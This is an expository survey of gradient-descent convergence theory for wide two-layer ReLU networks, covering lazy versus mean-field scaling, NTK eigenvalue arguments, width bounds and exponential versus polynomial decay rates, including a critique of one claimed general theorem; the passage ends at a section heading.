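# Convergence of gradient descent on wide ReLU networks to a target function, and how fast the training error decays

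## The network, the target and what a rate of decay means

A two-layer ReLU network is one of the simplest neural networks, and much of the theory of neural network training is about it. The network takes a vector of numbers x, passes it through a layer of m neurons and adds up their outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to bring the output closer to a target function, written f*. When the network has many more neurons than the task needs, the error on the training data often falls to almost nothing. This is not guaranteed, because gradient descent only moves in directions that reduce the error and can stop at weights where the error is still large. Mathematicians have nonetheless proved convergence in several settings. The error falls exponentially with training time in some of them and as a power of training time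 in others.

### The model and its error

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, the function max(z, 0). Neuron i has input weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and the network computes

f(x) = s · Σ aᵢ max(wᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0), with the sum running over i = 1, …, m,

where s is a fixed factor that depends on the number of neurons. Each neuron outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 and grows linearly on the other, so it affects the network only on its active half-space. Many papers leave out the bias, which costs nothing: a constant extra coordinate in x does the same job.

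The training sample consists of n inputs xⱼ with the target's values at them. The training error, or empirical risk, is half the mean squared difference,

L = (1/2n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))².

The population risk is the same quantity averaged over the input distribution. If the observed values are noisy, the target is the average value at a given x. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, subtract the loss caused by noise alone, so a perfect fit to the target has zero loss.

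Write θ for all the weights together. Gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ) at each step, with step size η. Most of the theory works instead with gradient flow, the limit of vanishing step size, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Gradient descent is exactly Euler's method for this equation, as Bach and Chizat (2022), in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, point out, so k steps of size η correspond roughly to time t = kη. (ReLU has no derivative at zero. Practitioners simply pick a value there, and the proofs have to cope with the kink.)

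A network is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data. At least one setting of the weights then fits every training point, but this does not explain why gradient descent finds such a setting.

### Convex in the output, not in the weights

The square loss is convex in the network's output, which means that the error of the average of two functions is never larger than the average of their errors. Every point where the gradient of a convex function vanishes is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck anywhere else. If training adjusted the output f directly, convergence would be easy to prove.

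But training adjusts the weights, and the error is not a convex function of them. For one neuron with no bias, the single input x = 1 and the target value 1, the output at positive w is aw and the error is ½(aw − 1)². The weights a = 2, w = ½ and a = ½, w = 2 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at a = w = 1.25, the output is about 1.56 and the error about 0.16. A convex function cannot be zero at two points and positive between them. Wider networks are also non-convex because swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the weights before and after the swap makes the two neurons identical and usually ruins the fit. If training changes only the output weights, the error is convex, because f is linear in those weights.

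Convexity also returns if we describe the network by a probability measure π over triples (a, w, b), called the parameter distribution, instead of a list of neurons. With s = 1/m, the output is the average of a·max(w·x + b, 0) under π. This is linear in π, so the error is convex in π. Fernández-Real and Figalli, in *The Continuous Formulation of Shallow Neural Networks as Wasserstein-Type Gradient Flows*, contrast this convex problem with the "heavily non-convex" one over finitely many weights. Averaging two parameter distributions pools the neurons of two networks, with half the probability on each network's neurons, and the pooled network outputs the average of the two functions.

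Gradient descent, though, moves each neuron continuously and does not pool neurons, so a flow that starts with m neurons never has more than m. Fernández-Real and Figalli note that such a flow can converge to a stationary point that is not the global minimum.

In experiments, Bach and Chizat generated a target from four ReLU neurons in the plane and trained networks of 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons on it. Five neurons are enough to represent the target, but training with five could fail to find it. With 100 or 1,000, every trained neuron ended up at one of the four that generated the data. Twenty neurons were also enough in their run, but Bach and Chizat leave open how to explain the success of such moderate widths mathematically.

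### Two ways to scale a wide network

The factor s looks like bookkeeping, but it decides how far neurons travel. Theorists use two choices, s = 1/√m and s = 1/m.

Suppose the initial weights are random, independent, centred on zero and of size about 1. The contributions of the m neurons then mostly cancel, so their sum has size about √m. An untrained network therefore has output of order 1 if the sum is multiplied by 1/√m, and of order 1/√m, which is close to zero for large m, if it is multiplied by 1/m.

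Training moves the neurons together, so their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. If every neuron shifts by a distance δ in a useful direction, the output changes by about s·m·δ. Matching the target takes a change of order 1, so δ must be about 1/(s·m). With s = 1/√m, δ is about 1/√m, or 0.01 in a network of 10,000 neurons. With s = 1/m, δ is about 1 at any width, which is as large as the weights.

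Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this heuristic into a criterion. They compare the relative change in the loss over one small step of gradient descent with the relative change in the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. If the loss drops substantially before the derivative has changed, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the initial weights, which they call lazy training. For two-layer networks with smooth neurons whose initial contributions average to zero, they bound the ratio of the derivative's change to the loss's change by a constant times (1/√m + 1/(s·m)). Training therefore becomes lazy whenever s·m grows without limit, as it does for s = 1/√m and many other choices. The critical case is s = 1/m, where the bound no longer shrinks to zero.

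Lazy training is also called the fixed-kernel regime because the matrix of similarities between inputs that governs it stays nearly constant. The regime with s = 1/m is called the mean-field regime. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) explain in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that the features are essentially frozen in lazy training but change by an order-one amount in the mean-field regime, and that the scaling, not merely the architecture, causes this difference.

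The two regimes also use different time scales. Under the factor 1/m, the gradient that reaches each neuron has size about 1/m, so the neurons of an infinitely wide network would not move. Papers on the mean-field regime therefore speed up the flow by a factor m and write dθ/dt = −m∇L(θ). Under 1/√m, the output changes at an order-one speed without this correction.

Whether initial weights count as large depends on the factor in front of the network. Multiplying all of a, w and b by a number λ multiplies the output by λ². A network with factor 1/√m and weights of order 1 is therefore the same function as a network with factor 1/m and weights of order m^(1/4), and gradient flow takes both through the same sequence of functions, up to a constant rescaling of time. With 10,000 neurons, the weights are ten times larger in the second notation than in the first. *On the Convergence of Gradient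 Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) avoids this ambiguity by using the path norm, which is s times the sum over neurons of |aᵢ| times the size of (wᵢ, bᵢ). The path norm starts at order √m in the fixed-kernel regime, and at order 1 with order-one weights and the factor 1/m.

Training can become lazy without any change in width. Chizat and colleagues kept the number of neurons fixed and raised the variance of the random initial weights, pairing neurons with opposite output weights so that the initial output stayed at zero. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) varied both the width and the scale of the weights in deeper networks. It gave the last layer weights of size α/√h, where h is the width, and found the boundary between feature and lazy training at α of order 1/√h. At that boundary the overall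 factor is of order 1/h, which is the mean-field scaling.

### What "converges to the target" can mean

The weakest claim is that the training error goes to zero, so the network reproduces the target at the n sample points. A stronger claim is that the population risk goes to zero, so f approaches f* in mean square over the whole input distribution. A separate claim is that each neuron's weights, or the parameter distribution at infinite width, converge to a limit.

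Fitting the sample is easy to separate from learning the function. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let the target be zero everywhere, and let the sample consist of x = 0 and x = 1. The network

4·max(x − ¼, 0) − 8·max(x − ½, 0) + 4·max(x − ¾, 0)

is zero at both sample points and rises to a peak of 1 at x = ½. Its training error is zero and its population risk is 1/12. More sample points narrow the gaps in which such a bump can hide, but any finite sample leaves some.

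That example only shows that bad fits exist, but gradient descent can also reach them. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent drives the training error of a wide enough network with the factor 1/√m to zero for any bounded values at the sample points, provided no two inputs are parallel. Their motivation was an earlier experiment in which networks fitted random labels substituted for the original ones. Random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new inputs, so a network can fit them perfectly only by memorising them.

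Chizat and colleagues trained 20 neurons on 15 points from a target made of three ReLU neurons. Small and large initial weights both brought the training error near zero, but the neurons reached the target's directions only when the initial weights were small. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 samples and 50 neurons, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the value for the linear approximation. Varying the width gave a similar result. In wide networks, the test error stayed fairly close to zero with the factor 1/m but was high with 1/√m. These tasks are synthetic and their target is itself a small ReLU network, which favours neurons that can move.

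Convergence of the weights neither follows from a good fit nor guarantees one. Doubling a and halving w and b leaves a neuron's output unchanged, so many sets of weights represent the same function and have the same error. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, describe a related ambiguity at infinite width. Neurons with positive and negative output weights can cancel, so every pair of populations with the right difference attains the same minimal error. For some targets, no parameter distribution of finite size gives f* exactly, so the error can approach zero only while the weights keep growing. Wojtowytsch allows for this case by stating a convergence criterion in terms of the function rather than the parameters.

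The weights of a narrow network can converge to a stationary point where the error is still high. Several of the best-known theorems nevertheless assume that training converges. Petit and colleagues, for instance, prove that if the parameter distribution converges under its Wasserstein gradient flow (the equation for the motion of all neurons at once), then the limit minimises the error, but they do not prove that it converges.

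### From the size of the gradient to a rate

Along gradient flow the chain rule gives

dL/dt = −|∇L|²,

with an extra factor m on the right if the flow runs on the mean-field clock. The error falls quickly where the gradient is large. A rate therefore follows from any guarantee that the gradient cannot be small while the error is still large.

If |∇L|² is at least cL for some constant c > 0, L decays slowest when L′ = −cL, which gives L(t) = L(0)·e^(−ct). Optimisation papers call this exponential decay a "linear" rate because the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line over time.

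Suppose the guarantee is weaker, |∇L|² ≥ c·L^(1+1/p) for some p > 0. The slowest case is now L′ = −c·L^(1+1/p). Differentiating L^(−1/p) shows that this quantity grows at the constant speed c/p, and so

L(t) = (L(0)^(−1/p) + ct/p)^(−p).

For large t this behaves like a constant times t^(−p), a polynomial rate. Inequalities of this kind are named after Stanisław Łojasiewicz. In the 2026 paper, Chizat and colleagues write the exponent as β. The decay is exponential for β = 1 and behaves like t^(−1/(β−1)) for β > 1, which is the same polynomial rate with β = 1 + 1/p.

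With c = 1 and a starting error of 1, the times come out as follows.

| Equation | Error at time t | Time to reach 0.01 | Time to reach 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L′ = −L | e^(−t) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| L′ = −L^(4/3), p = 3 | (1 + t/3)^(−3) | 10.9 | 61.6 |
| L′ = −L², p = 1 | 1/(1 + t) | 99 | 9,999 |

If the loss decays exponentially, reducing it by another factor of 100 always takes the same additional time. With polynomial decay of exponent p, each such reduction multiplies the total training time by about 100^(1/p) once t is large, which is roughly 4.6 for p = 3 and 100 for p = 1. Here p always refers to the loss, which is a squared quantity, so the typical distance between f and f* decays with exponent p/2.

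Polynomial rates arise when the loss is flat near its minimum. In one dimension, L = x² has |∇L|² = 4L and decays exponentially. The flatter loss L = |x|³ has |∇L|² = 9·L^(4/3), which gives p = 3, and L = x⁴ gives p = 2. As the power of x grows, p falls towards 1.

The loss of a ReLU network can be this flat near its minimum even for a very simple target. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study a target that is one ReLU neuron, with Gaussian inputs and the population risk as the loss. With one trained neuron, the error decays exponentially. For two or more, earlier work altered the form of the network to make the loss smooth and showed that |∇L| is at least of order L near the optimum, so |∇L|² ≥ cL² and the rate is t^(−1). Xu and Du raised this lower bound to order L^(2/3), so |∇L|² is at least of order L^(4/3)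 and the rate is t^(−3). Their proof also works without altering the network, but the faster rate comes from the sharper gradient bound. A lower bound on the gradient gives only an upper bound on the error, so they proved separately that the error cannot fall faster than t^(−3) from typical random starting weights.

The speed of decay also depends on the constant c, which can be tiny. With c = 0.001, exponential decay takes about 4,600 units of time to bring the error from 1 to 0.01, while the p = 3 equation with c = 1 takes about 11. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the constant depends on the training inputs and not on the number of neurons, so making the network wider than the theorem requires does not improve the guaranteed speed.

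## Large initial weights and exponential decay on a finite sample

In the fixed-kernel regime, the constant c in the inequality |∇L|² ≥ cL comes from the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. Many later proofs follow the plan Du and colleagues used in 2018.

### The equation for the residuals

Du and colleagues use the factor 1/√m and no biases. They draw the input weights wᵢ from a standard Gaussian, set each output weight aᵢ to +1 or −1 at random, and at first train only the input weights. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ have length 1.

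The residual at the j-th input is rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ). The loss in their proof is ½Σrⱼ², without the factor 1/n, so the training error decays n times faster than it would under the mean loss. The rates below are for their loss, and dividing them by n gives the rates for the mean loss.

Gradient flow moves neuron i according to

dwᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ/√m) Σ rₖxₖ, with the sum running over the inputs xₖ on which the neuron is active.

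If the neuron is also active on xⱼ, this motion changes f(xⱼ) at the speed (aᵢ/√m) xⱼ·dwᵢ/dt. Since aᵢ² = 1, adding up all neurons gives

drⱼ/dt = −Σₖ Hⱼₖrₖ, where Hⱼₖ = (xⱼ·xₖ) × (the share of neurons active on both xⱼ and xₖ).

The n × n matrix H is called the kernel matrix, or neural tangent kernel matrix. In vector form the equation is dr/dt = −Hr, which holds at any width. H changes only when a neuron switches on or off at a training input. The squared norm of the loss gradient equals r·Hr. If no eigenvalue of H falls below λ, |r|² decays at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

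At the start of training, an infinitely wide network has a fixed H. A random Gaussian direction has a positive product with two inputs at angle θ with probability (π − θ)/(2π), so the limit matrix has the entries

H∞ⱼₖ = xⱼ·xₖ (π − arccos(xⱼ·xₖ)) / (2π).

Its diagonal entries are ½, because half of all neurons are active on any given input.

If two inputs are 60 degrees apart, their inner product is ½ and a third of the neurons are active on both, so the off-diagonal entry is 1/6. The diagonal entries are ½, which makes the eigenvalues of the matrix 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of the two residuals decays like e^(−2t/3) and their difference like e^(−t/3), so the network learns what the two target values have in common twice as fast as it learns how they differ.

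### Why the matrix stays close to its start

Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. Du and colleagues proved that if the target values are bounded and m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights

|r(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) |r(0)|² for all t.

The proof first compares the random matrix H(0) with its limit H∞. Each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, so it differs from its limit by about √(log(n/δ)/m). Summing the errors over all n² entries shows that H(0) is within λ₀/4 of H∞ once m exceeds a constant multiple of (n²/λ₀²)·log(n/δ). The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then at least ¾λ₀.

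This is useful only if λ₀ is positive, which holds when no two inputs are parallel. To see why, let fⱼ(w) equal xⱼ where w·xⱼ ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. The entries of H∞ are the averages of fᵢ(w)·fⱼ(w) over w, so H∞ has a zero eigenvalue only if Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ vanishes for some coefficients cⱼ that are not all zero. Each fⱼ jumps by xⱼ across the hyperplane w·xⱼ = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes are all different, and some point on the j-th hyperplane lies on none of the others. Only fⱼ jumps at that point, so no other term can cancel the jump of cⱼxⱼ, and cⱼ must be zero for every j.

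Opposite inputs count as parallel here because, in a network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x, so the network cannot fit arbitrary values at many pairs x and −x. Biases remove this problem because two different inputs are never parallel once a constant coordinate is appended to each.

Next, suppose that no neuron has moved further than a small distance R. A neuron can have switched on or off at xⱼ only if it started with |w·xⱼ| < R. The probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π). With R equal to a small constant times δλ₀/n², the switches change H by less than λ₀/4, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

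As long as that is true, d|r|²/dt = −2r·Hr ≤ −λ₀|r|², which gives the exponential decay. It also limits how far neurons travel. The speed of a neuron is at most √(n/m)·|r(t)|, and |r(t)| shrinks at least like e^(−λ₀t/2). Integrating over all time bounds the total distance by

2√n·|r(0)| / (√m·λ₀).

(The main text of the paper drops the factor 2, but the appendix keeps it. Only the constant in the width condition changes.)

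Decay relies on a stable matrix, stability on short movements, and short movements on decay. To avoid circularity, consider the first time at which some neuron has moved a distance R. Until then the matrix is stable and the residuals decay, so the neuron moves at most the distance in the last formula. If m is large enough that this distance is below R, no neuron ever moves a distance R. Substituting the value of R and a bound of order n/δ for |r(0)|² gives the required width.

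The same argument works for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n². Du and colleagues show that after k steps, |r|² is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k times its initial value. The argument also works when both layers are trained, but the required width grows by a logarithmic factor. In experiments with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions and random target values, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and their weights moved less.

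The width in the theorem is far beyond that of any real network. For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10²⁵ neurons before multiplying by the constant.

### Close inputs make the guarantee weak

For two inputs at angle θ, the smaller eigenvalue of H∞ is ½ − ½cos θ·(1 − θ/π). It corresponds to the difference between the two residuals and is approximately θ/(2π) when θ is small.

| Angle | Smallest eigenvalue | Time to cut the squared difference by a factor of 100 |
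|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 4.6 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 6.9 |
| 30° | 0.139 | 16.5 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 66 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 807 |

The network gives two neighbouring inputs different values mainly through neurons that are active on only one of them. These make up only a fraction θ/π of the neurons, where θ is the angle between the inputs. When θ = 0, the inputs coincide and no network can give them different values.

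Adding inputs cannot raise λ₀, because the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is never above that of any pair of inputs. The closest pair therefore limits λ₀. If n inputs lie on a half-circle, some pair is within about π/n of each other, and λ₀ is at most about 1/(2n). The width required for the guarantee then grows at least like n¹⁰, since λ₀ enters to the fourth power. When training uses the mean loss, the guaranteed rate λ₀/n is at most about 1/(2n²). *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) avoids assuming a positive smallest eigenvalue for this reason.

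The bound describes the worst case, and the error decays much faster for a reasonable target. Suppose two inputs are 1 degree apart, the target values are 1 and 0.99, and the initial output is zero. Nearly all of the error lies in the sum of the residuals, which decays fast. In the infinitely wide network, the squared error falls by a factor of more than 10,000 within five units of time, while the theorem guarantees a reduction of only 1.4 per cent. Most of the small error that remains later comes from the difference of the residuals, whose contribution to the squared error falls by a factor of 100 about every 800 units of time.

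Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, found the same pattern in real data. They trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and split the residuals into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component of the initial residual was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue. If this proportionality holds at the start, they proved, the loss after t steps is close to a constant times

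Σ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t),

where the sum runs over all n eigenvalues. For a convolutional network on 1,000 images this formula followed the actual training curve, whereas the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue was almost flat.

The formula also shows how a sum of exponentials can look like a power of time. If the eigenvalues fall off like i^(−q) with q > 1, then in Marreddy and Liu's analysis gradient descent needs about ε^(−q/(q−1)) steps, up to a logarithm, to bring the loss down to ε. For q = 2, the loss then falls like t^(−1/2). The exponential rate set by the smallest eigenvalue takes over only when the loss is down to about n^(1−q), which shrinks as the sample grows. With one hidden layer, their theorem improves the rate but still needs a width proportional to λ₀^(−10), and it assumes that the network depends smoothly on its weights, which is not true of ReLU networks.

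Noise in the target values removes the advantage, because neighbouring inputs then have unrelated errors. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that gradient flow on the mean loss, with any fixed, bounded and continuous kernel, takes an expected time of at least order n to fit a fixed fraction of the noise.

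### An effect of scale

Chizat and colleagues' account of lazy training applies beyond neural networks. They multiply the output of any smooth model by a factor α and divide the loss by α², which keeps the speed of training comparable. Using the factor 1/√m instead of 1/m amounts to setting α = √m.

A model with a single weight is enough to see the effect. Let f = α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, where f = 0, and let the target value be −1. Gradient flow on the rescaled loss gives

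df/dt = −4w²(f + 1).

For α = 100, w² only has to fall from 1 to 0.99. The rate 4w² therefore stays between 3.96 and 4, so the residual f + 1 decays exponentially. For α = 1, with everything else unchanged, w has to fall to zero, and the rate falls to zero with it. The residual is then 1/(1 + 4t), which decays polynomially.

For a general smooth model whose initial output is zero, Chizat and colleagues proved that over any fixed training time the weights move by order 1/α and stay within order 1/α² of the path they would take under the linear approximation. Suppose the initial kernel matrix also has a positive smallest eigenvalue σ², so that the model can adjust its outputs at the n sample points independently. Then, under the square loss and for large enough α, the distance to the target values decays at least as fast as e^(−σ²t/4). Chizat and colleagues leave the non-differentiability of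 ReLU at zero to proofs like that of Du and colleagues.

Chizat and colleagues showed that when a model has too few weights to match the target, training at large α still converges exponentially, but in general only to a local minimum. So neither a large α nor exponential convergence guarantees that the error goes to zero.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether image classifiers work this way. A widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with α = 10⁷. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent. The large-α networks did not fit their training data either, with training accuracies of 61.0 and 55.0 per cent. They attribute such low training accuracy to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest.

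*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the difference between the outputs of a two-layer network of width m and its infinite-width limit. The limiting network's output at a test input is a Gaussian random variable at every training time. The Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions measures how far one must shift probability to turn one into the other. Its square is at most of order log(m)/m for training times up to some power of m. The bound requires a bounded activation function with a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, so it does not cover ReLU.

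### How many neurons the proofs need

Li and Liang (2018) proved a similar result earlier, but the width it required grew with the desired accuracy, so it did not prove that a network of fixed width could reach zero error. Du and colleagues removed that dependence, though their required width, of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, could still be improved. Most of that width is needed to keep the matrix stable during training, since controlling the initial matrix takes only about n²/λ₀² neurons.

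According to *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019), Song and Yang lowered the required width to (n⁴/λ₀⁴)·ln(n/δ). The same paper proves that a width of order n² is enough for activation functions that meet certain conditions. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi treated both smooth activations and ReLU in *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019). *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (He, 2022) gives their widths as n² for smooth activations and n⁴ for ReLU. These powers leave out the dependence on the smallest eigenvalue, which shrinks with n, so the actual requirements are stricter than they appear.

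Much smaller widths are possible under other assumptions. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Ji and Telgarsky needed a width of only a power of log n for the logistic loss, which is used for classification. For the square loss, about log n neurons are enough if the input dimension is of order n², according to *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025). *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) improves the guarantees for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs and arbitrary target values. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent also converges far outside the fixed-kernel regime, where this method of proof stops working.

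Two papers from October 2026 sharpen individual steps. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* concerns networks that solve differential equations. It tracks the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, instead of the kernel matrix formed from its products. This reduces the required width by a factor of 1/λ₀, to order 1/λ₀³, apart from factors that depend on the data and the equation. The proof needs each neuron's gradient to vary continuously with its weights, which fails for ReLU. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* controls the initial weights of deep networks with layers of width about n/λ₁, up to logarithms, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix. This result concerns the start of training, which was never the step that required the most width in two-layer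 networks.

Park and colleagues instead changed the initial weights of a two-layer ReLU network. Most of their neurons start out active only on a cap of the sphere small enough to contain at most one training input when the inputs are well separated. These neurons add a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, which keeps its smallest eigenvalue away from zero for that sample. Pairing neurons with opposite output weights again makes the initial output zero. With high probability, the residuals decay exponentially and the weights converge to values that fit the sample exactly.

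The training time in this guarantee grows like n³, up to logarithmic factors, because few caps contain any given input. For inputs on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, one choice of settings in the paper requires a width of order n¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors. The network then fits noisy values while its error over the whole input distribution goes to zero as n grows.

### A claim for every architecture

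In *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, Jakhmola (2025) claims a result that would make these widths unnecessary. According to the main theorem, gradient flow reduces the training error exponentially with probability 1 whenever the network has at least as many weights as target values to fit. The theorem covers piecewise polynomial activations such as leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a line of small positive slope, and a corollary extends it to ReLU.

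The step from leaky ReLU to ReLU does not hold. Jakhmola compares the kernel matrix G of the leaky network with the kernel matrix G̃ of a network whose activation is the identity. Jakhmola asserts that every entry of G is at least as large as the matching entry of G̃, and concludes that r·Gr ≥ r·G̃r for the residual vector r. The inequality does not follow. For example, every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix of ones is at least as large as the matching entry of the identity matrix, but for r = (1, −1) the quadratic form is 0 for the matrix of ones and 2 for the identity matrix. When two residuals have opposite signs, a larger off-diagonal entry makes r·Gr smaller.

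The argument would fail even if this inference were repaired. The comparison of entries is wrong, because leaky ReLU has a smaller slope than the identity on negative inputs, which makes the diagonal entries of G smaller in a two-layer network. The comparison network is also linear in x, so without biases its kernel matrix has rank at most d for inputs in d dimensions. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero when n exceeds d, and in that case even a valid comparison would give no convergence rate.

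The corollary is false as stated. A counterexample is a network of m ReLU neurons without biases, with Gaussian initial weights, trained on one input with a nonzero target value. With probability 2^(−m), every neuron starts inactive on that input, so the output and all gradients are zero and the error never changes. This probability is tiny for wide networks but never zero, which is why Du and colleagues allow for a failure probability δ.

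The theorem for piecewise polynomial activations has gaps as well. Jakhmola argues that the kernel matrix is singular with probability zero at any fixed time, and infers that it is never singular during training. The inference is invalid, because a point that starts at a random place between 0 and 1 and moves left at unit speed is at 0 with probability zero at any fixed time, yet it always passes through 0. The theorem's conditions also allow the identity function as the activation. A network with that activation, one-dimensional inputs and no biases computes cx for some number c, so it cannot take the value 1 at two different inputs, however many weights it has.

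Finally, the rate in the theorem is the smallest eigenvalue over a training period from 0 to T, and it may shrink to zero as T grows, so the bound does not distinguish exponential from polynomial decay. For example, an error of 1/(1 + t) stays below e^(−ct) up to time T if c = ln(1 + T)/T. The bound also allows the error to level off above zero. The experiments in the paper do not show how the error decays for ReLU, because all of them use leaky ReLU. They run for 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, a total training time of 0.1.

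## Polynomial decay toward the target when neurons hardly move

On a finite sample, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix determines the exponential rate. When the network is trained to match the target over the whole input distribution, the matrix becomes an operator with infinitely many eigenvalues, which tend to zero. The error can still vanish, but for most targets it decays as a negative power of training time.

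### From a matrix to an integral operator

Take the network of Du and colleagues, with the factor 1/√m, fixed output weights of ±1 and inputs of length 1, and let the width go to infinity. If gradient flow reduces the population risk for an input distribution ρ, the residual is a function r(x) = f(x) − f*(x) that follows

dr/dt = −Ar, where (Ar)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) r(x′) dρ(x′).

The kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π) is the same function that gave the entries of H∞. The operator A has orthonormal eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If cₖ is the coefficient of φₖ in the initial residual, each coefficient decays independently of the others, and

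L(t) = ½ Σ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt).

The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which is ½, so they tend to zero. If the initial residual equals φₖ, the loss decays exponentially at the rate 2λₖ. This rate tends to zero as k grows, so no single exponential rate holds for all targets.

Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, worked out what this means for large samples. Under the mean loss, the eigenvalues of H/n set the speed of training. Su and Yang proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each eigenvalue of the initial H/n differs from the corresponding eigenvalue of A by at most

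√(log(4n²/δ)/m) + √(8 log(4/δ)/n).

If the width grows faster than log n, the smallest eigenvalue of H/n therefore goes to zero as n grows, and so does the rate guaranteed by the earlier theorems. Larger steps do not help, because the largest eigenvalue stays near a positive constant and limits the step size.

A constant rate returns if the target lies in the leading eigenspaces. Suppose f* is a combination of eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are all at least λ > 0. Su and Yang trained the input weights by gradient descent with step size 1, starting from paired neurons whose outputs cancel. After t steps, the root-mean-square training error is at most

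(1 − ¾λ)^t + C/√n,

where C depends on the gap between λ and the next smaller eigenvalue but not on n. A width of order n log n is enough, far below the n⁶ of Du and colleagues. In exchange, the bound covers only about the first log n steps and levels off at order 1/√n, so it does not show that the training error reaches zero. If f* lies partly outside the leading eigenspaces, the bound gains a term proportional to the largest pointwise error of the projection onto them.

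Polynomials are the main example. When inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the higher-dimensional counterparts of sine and cosine waves. A polynomial of degree ℓ contains only harmonics up to degree ℓ. In Su and Yang's experiments with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, the networks learned random linear targets faster than random quadratic ones, and training was slower in higher dimensions.

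### How a sum of exponentials becomes a power of time

Most targets have components in infinitely many eigenspaces. Let λₖ = k^(−α) and cₖ² = k^(−β), with β > 1 so that the initial error is finite. At time t, the factor e^(−2λₖt) is close to zero if k is well below (2t)^(1/α) and close to one if k is well above it. Training has thus removed roughly the first N = (2t)^(1/α) components and has hardly touched the rest. What remains is about

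½ Σ k^(−β) over k > N, which is of order N^(−(β−1)), or t^(−(β−1)/α).

Replacing the full sum by an integral and substituting u = 2t·k^(−α) also gives the constant:

L(t) ≈ (1/(2α)) Γ((β−1)/α) · (2t)^(−(β−1)/α),

where Γ is the gamma function.

For α = 2 and β = 4 the exponent is 3/2, and L(t) is approximately 0.078·t^(−1.5). At t = 10, the exact sum is 0.00248, which agrees with this formula to three digits. By then the second component has lost more than 99 per cent of its squared size, while the tenth still has 82 per cent. Every component decays exponentially, but slower components make up most of the remaining loss as training goes on. Training a hundred times longer reduces the loss by a factor of 1,000.

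A steeper spectrum (larger α) slows training, and a target with smaller high-order coefficients (larger β) speeds it up. Marreddy and Liu's power law is the case β = α, where the exponent is (α − 1)/α.

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021) derived this law for linearised training in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*. They need a power law only for the tail sums Σ cₖ² over k > N, so individual coefficients may fluctuate. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) assumes the same two power laws because kernel spectra measured on realistic data sets have this form. In that model, the test loss also depends on sample size and network size, and is generally determined by whichever of time, data and network size is scarcest.

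### The spectrum of the ReLU kernel

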